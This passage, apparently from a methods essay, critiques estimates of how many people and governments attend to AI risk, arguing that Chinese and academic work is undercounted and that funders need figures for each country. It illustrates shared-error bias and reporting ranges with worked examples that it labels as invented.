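Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, estimates that a few thousand people now focus on the most important risks. She also cites a 2025 count of 1,100, which she says may be too low because it includes only organizations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives the same figures and explanation. Neither page breaks the figures down by country. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, counting people at other organizations reduces estimated neglectedness to about a third of what the 1,100 figure implies, even though no one has joined the field.

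The list behind the 1,100 figure names its organizations, and only about five are Chinese. Together they have roughly 45 people, or 4 percent of the total, while the EU's AI Office alone has 50. Shanghai AI Lab is missing, even though it has tested models for frontier risks. The list also includes ten people at China's AI safety association, although AI Frontiers found that the association had no dedicated staff in 2025. Chinese work may be especially easy to miss when the rule is based on branding, since a Chinese institute may describe safety research as security or governance.

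A similar error arose earlier from leaving out academics. In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people were working on how to make AI safe. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that, to within an order of magnitude, academics in neighboring fields were contributing at least as much as people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The argument relies on rough models, and the post presents its exact figures with low confidence. If the two contributions were equal, the omission made the problem look twice as neglected as it was.

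Some estimates are clearer about geography. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a Georgetown project that tracks research and technology, covers AI safety papers through 2023 and finds that American universities and companies published the most, followed by those of China, the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada. Concordia AI built a database of Chinese safety papers from April 2023 to May 2024, and says it included only work on frontier models with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. A funder can see what each source covers, but their definitions may differ too much to combine them into an estimate of China's share of the world total.

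All these estimates count researchers or papers, which are a poor proxy for government attention. A country could have hundreds of safety researchers and a government that ignores them, or very few researchers and a government that follows AI risk closely.

### Why a funder needs a figure for each country

A global average can be right while the figures behind it are badly wrong. Return to the example in which every government's true share is 2 percent. Suppose a researcher enters China as 0.1 percent because records are missing, and the United States as 3.5 percent because Congress publishes so much talk:

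0.45 × 3.5 + 0.35 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 2 = 2.01 percent

The average is almost exactly right because the two errors happen to offset each other. But a foundation deciding whether to fund work in Washington or Beijing would conclude that the risk was 35 times more neglected in China, when it was equally neglected in both countries.

Even an accurate average leaves out differences between countries that matter to a funder. If American attention is really 3 percent and Chinese attention 0.5 percent, the formula makes an extra unit of attention in China worth six times as much as one in the United States, all else being equal.

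But all else is rarely equal. 80,000 Hours multiplies neglectedness by solvability, which depends on how much of the problem a doubling of effort would solve. Foreign foundations face legal and political limits on their work in China. If those limits mean a given grant can achieve only a tenth as much there, the sixfold advantage becomes a disadvantage, because 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. To make that adjustment, a funder needs a separate figure for each country rather than a single global one.

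Using a global average also means assuming that attention in one capital can replace attention in another. This is partly true of research, since a test developed in London to detect dangerous capabilities can be useful in Beijing. It is less true of regulation, because British ministers have no power to inspect a laboratory in Shanghai, however much time they spend on AI risk.

### Errors that every source shares

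Hilton expected his estimate to contain several mistakes and hoped they would "roughly cancel out overall." Independent mistakes tend to cancel. If ten sources are each typically off by 30 percent, some too high and others too low, their average is typically off by about 9.5 percent.

Shared mistakes don't cancel. If b is the error that all the sources have in common, σ is the typical size of their independent errors, and n is the number of sources:

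expected squared error of the average = b² + σ²/n

Adding sources shrinks the second term but not the first. If all the sources miss the same fifth of the world's activity, their average will be about 20 percent too low, whether there are ten sources or a hundred. The same is true of a geometric mean.

Many estimates of attention to AI risk draw on the same material, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are accurate. Several English-language reports on China, for example, may rely on one translated speech, one newsletter and the same few experts. 80,000 Hours made a similar point in 2014 when it said that rough measures of how much society cares become useful when several independent methods are available. A study of Chinese originals, or of ministries' replies to delegates' proposals, would add more information than another summary in English.

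### What to report

Researchers should publish a figure for each country and give the global result as a range. In the worked example, if researchers can't tell from the available records whether China's share is closer to 0.1 or 6 percent, they should report a global result of 1.3 to 3.4 percent. They should also state the weights and how many of the underlying records were available.

If researchers have to mark China as unavailable, the other three governments in the example still average 2 percent and account for 65 percent of the weight. Reporting "2 percent, excluding China" is accurate and shows readers what is missing. When researchers search a good record for a country and find nothing, they should report the highest share consistent with that result instead of dividing by zero.

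### Are the estimates too crude to be worth correcting?

Hilton spent only about two days on his estimate because he thought more work wouldn't change anyone's decision. A rougher version that took three or four hours had given 300 people instead of 400, and the field is tiny by either estimate.

80,000 Hours' scoring system supports this objection. Two points on its scale represent a factor of ten, so a 1.5-fold error shifts a score by about a third of a point and a 1.7-fold error by slightly less than half a point. The organization treats a difference of three points or less between problems as a close call. Correcting China's figure in the worked example would therefore hardly ever change whether AI risk ranks above a problem such as climate change. Someone who needs only that comparison can reasonably skip the correction.

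The errors are much larger for someone choosing between countries. Entering China as 0.1 percent instead of 2 percent overstates neglectedness in China itself by a factor of 20, or 2.6 points. The gap between 0.1 and 6 percent is a factor of 60, or about 3.6 points, which is more than the margin for a close call. These figures are invented, but the real Chinese records are at least as uncertain. The interval for AI's share of Politburo study sessions runs from 0.1 to 20 percent, a factor of 200.

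The most important corrections take little work. Marking a country as unavailable requires no extra research, and neither does removing dismissive speeches if coders have already recorded each speaker's view. If researchers have limited time for further corrections, they should start with the Chinese records, because changing China's entry from 0.1 to 6 percent moves the global average in the example by about two percentage points, while the same change for Britain moves it by 0.3.
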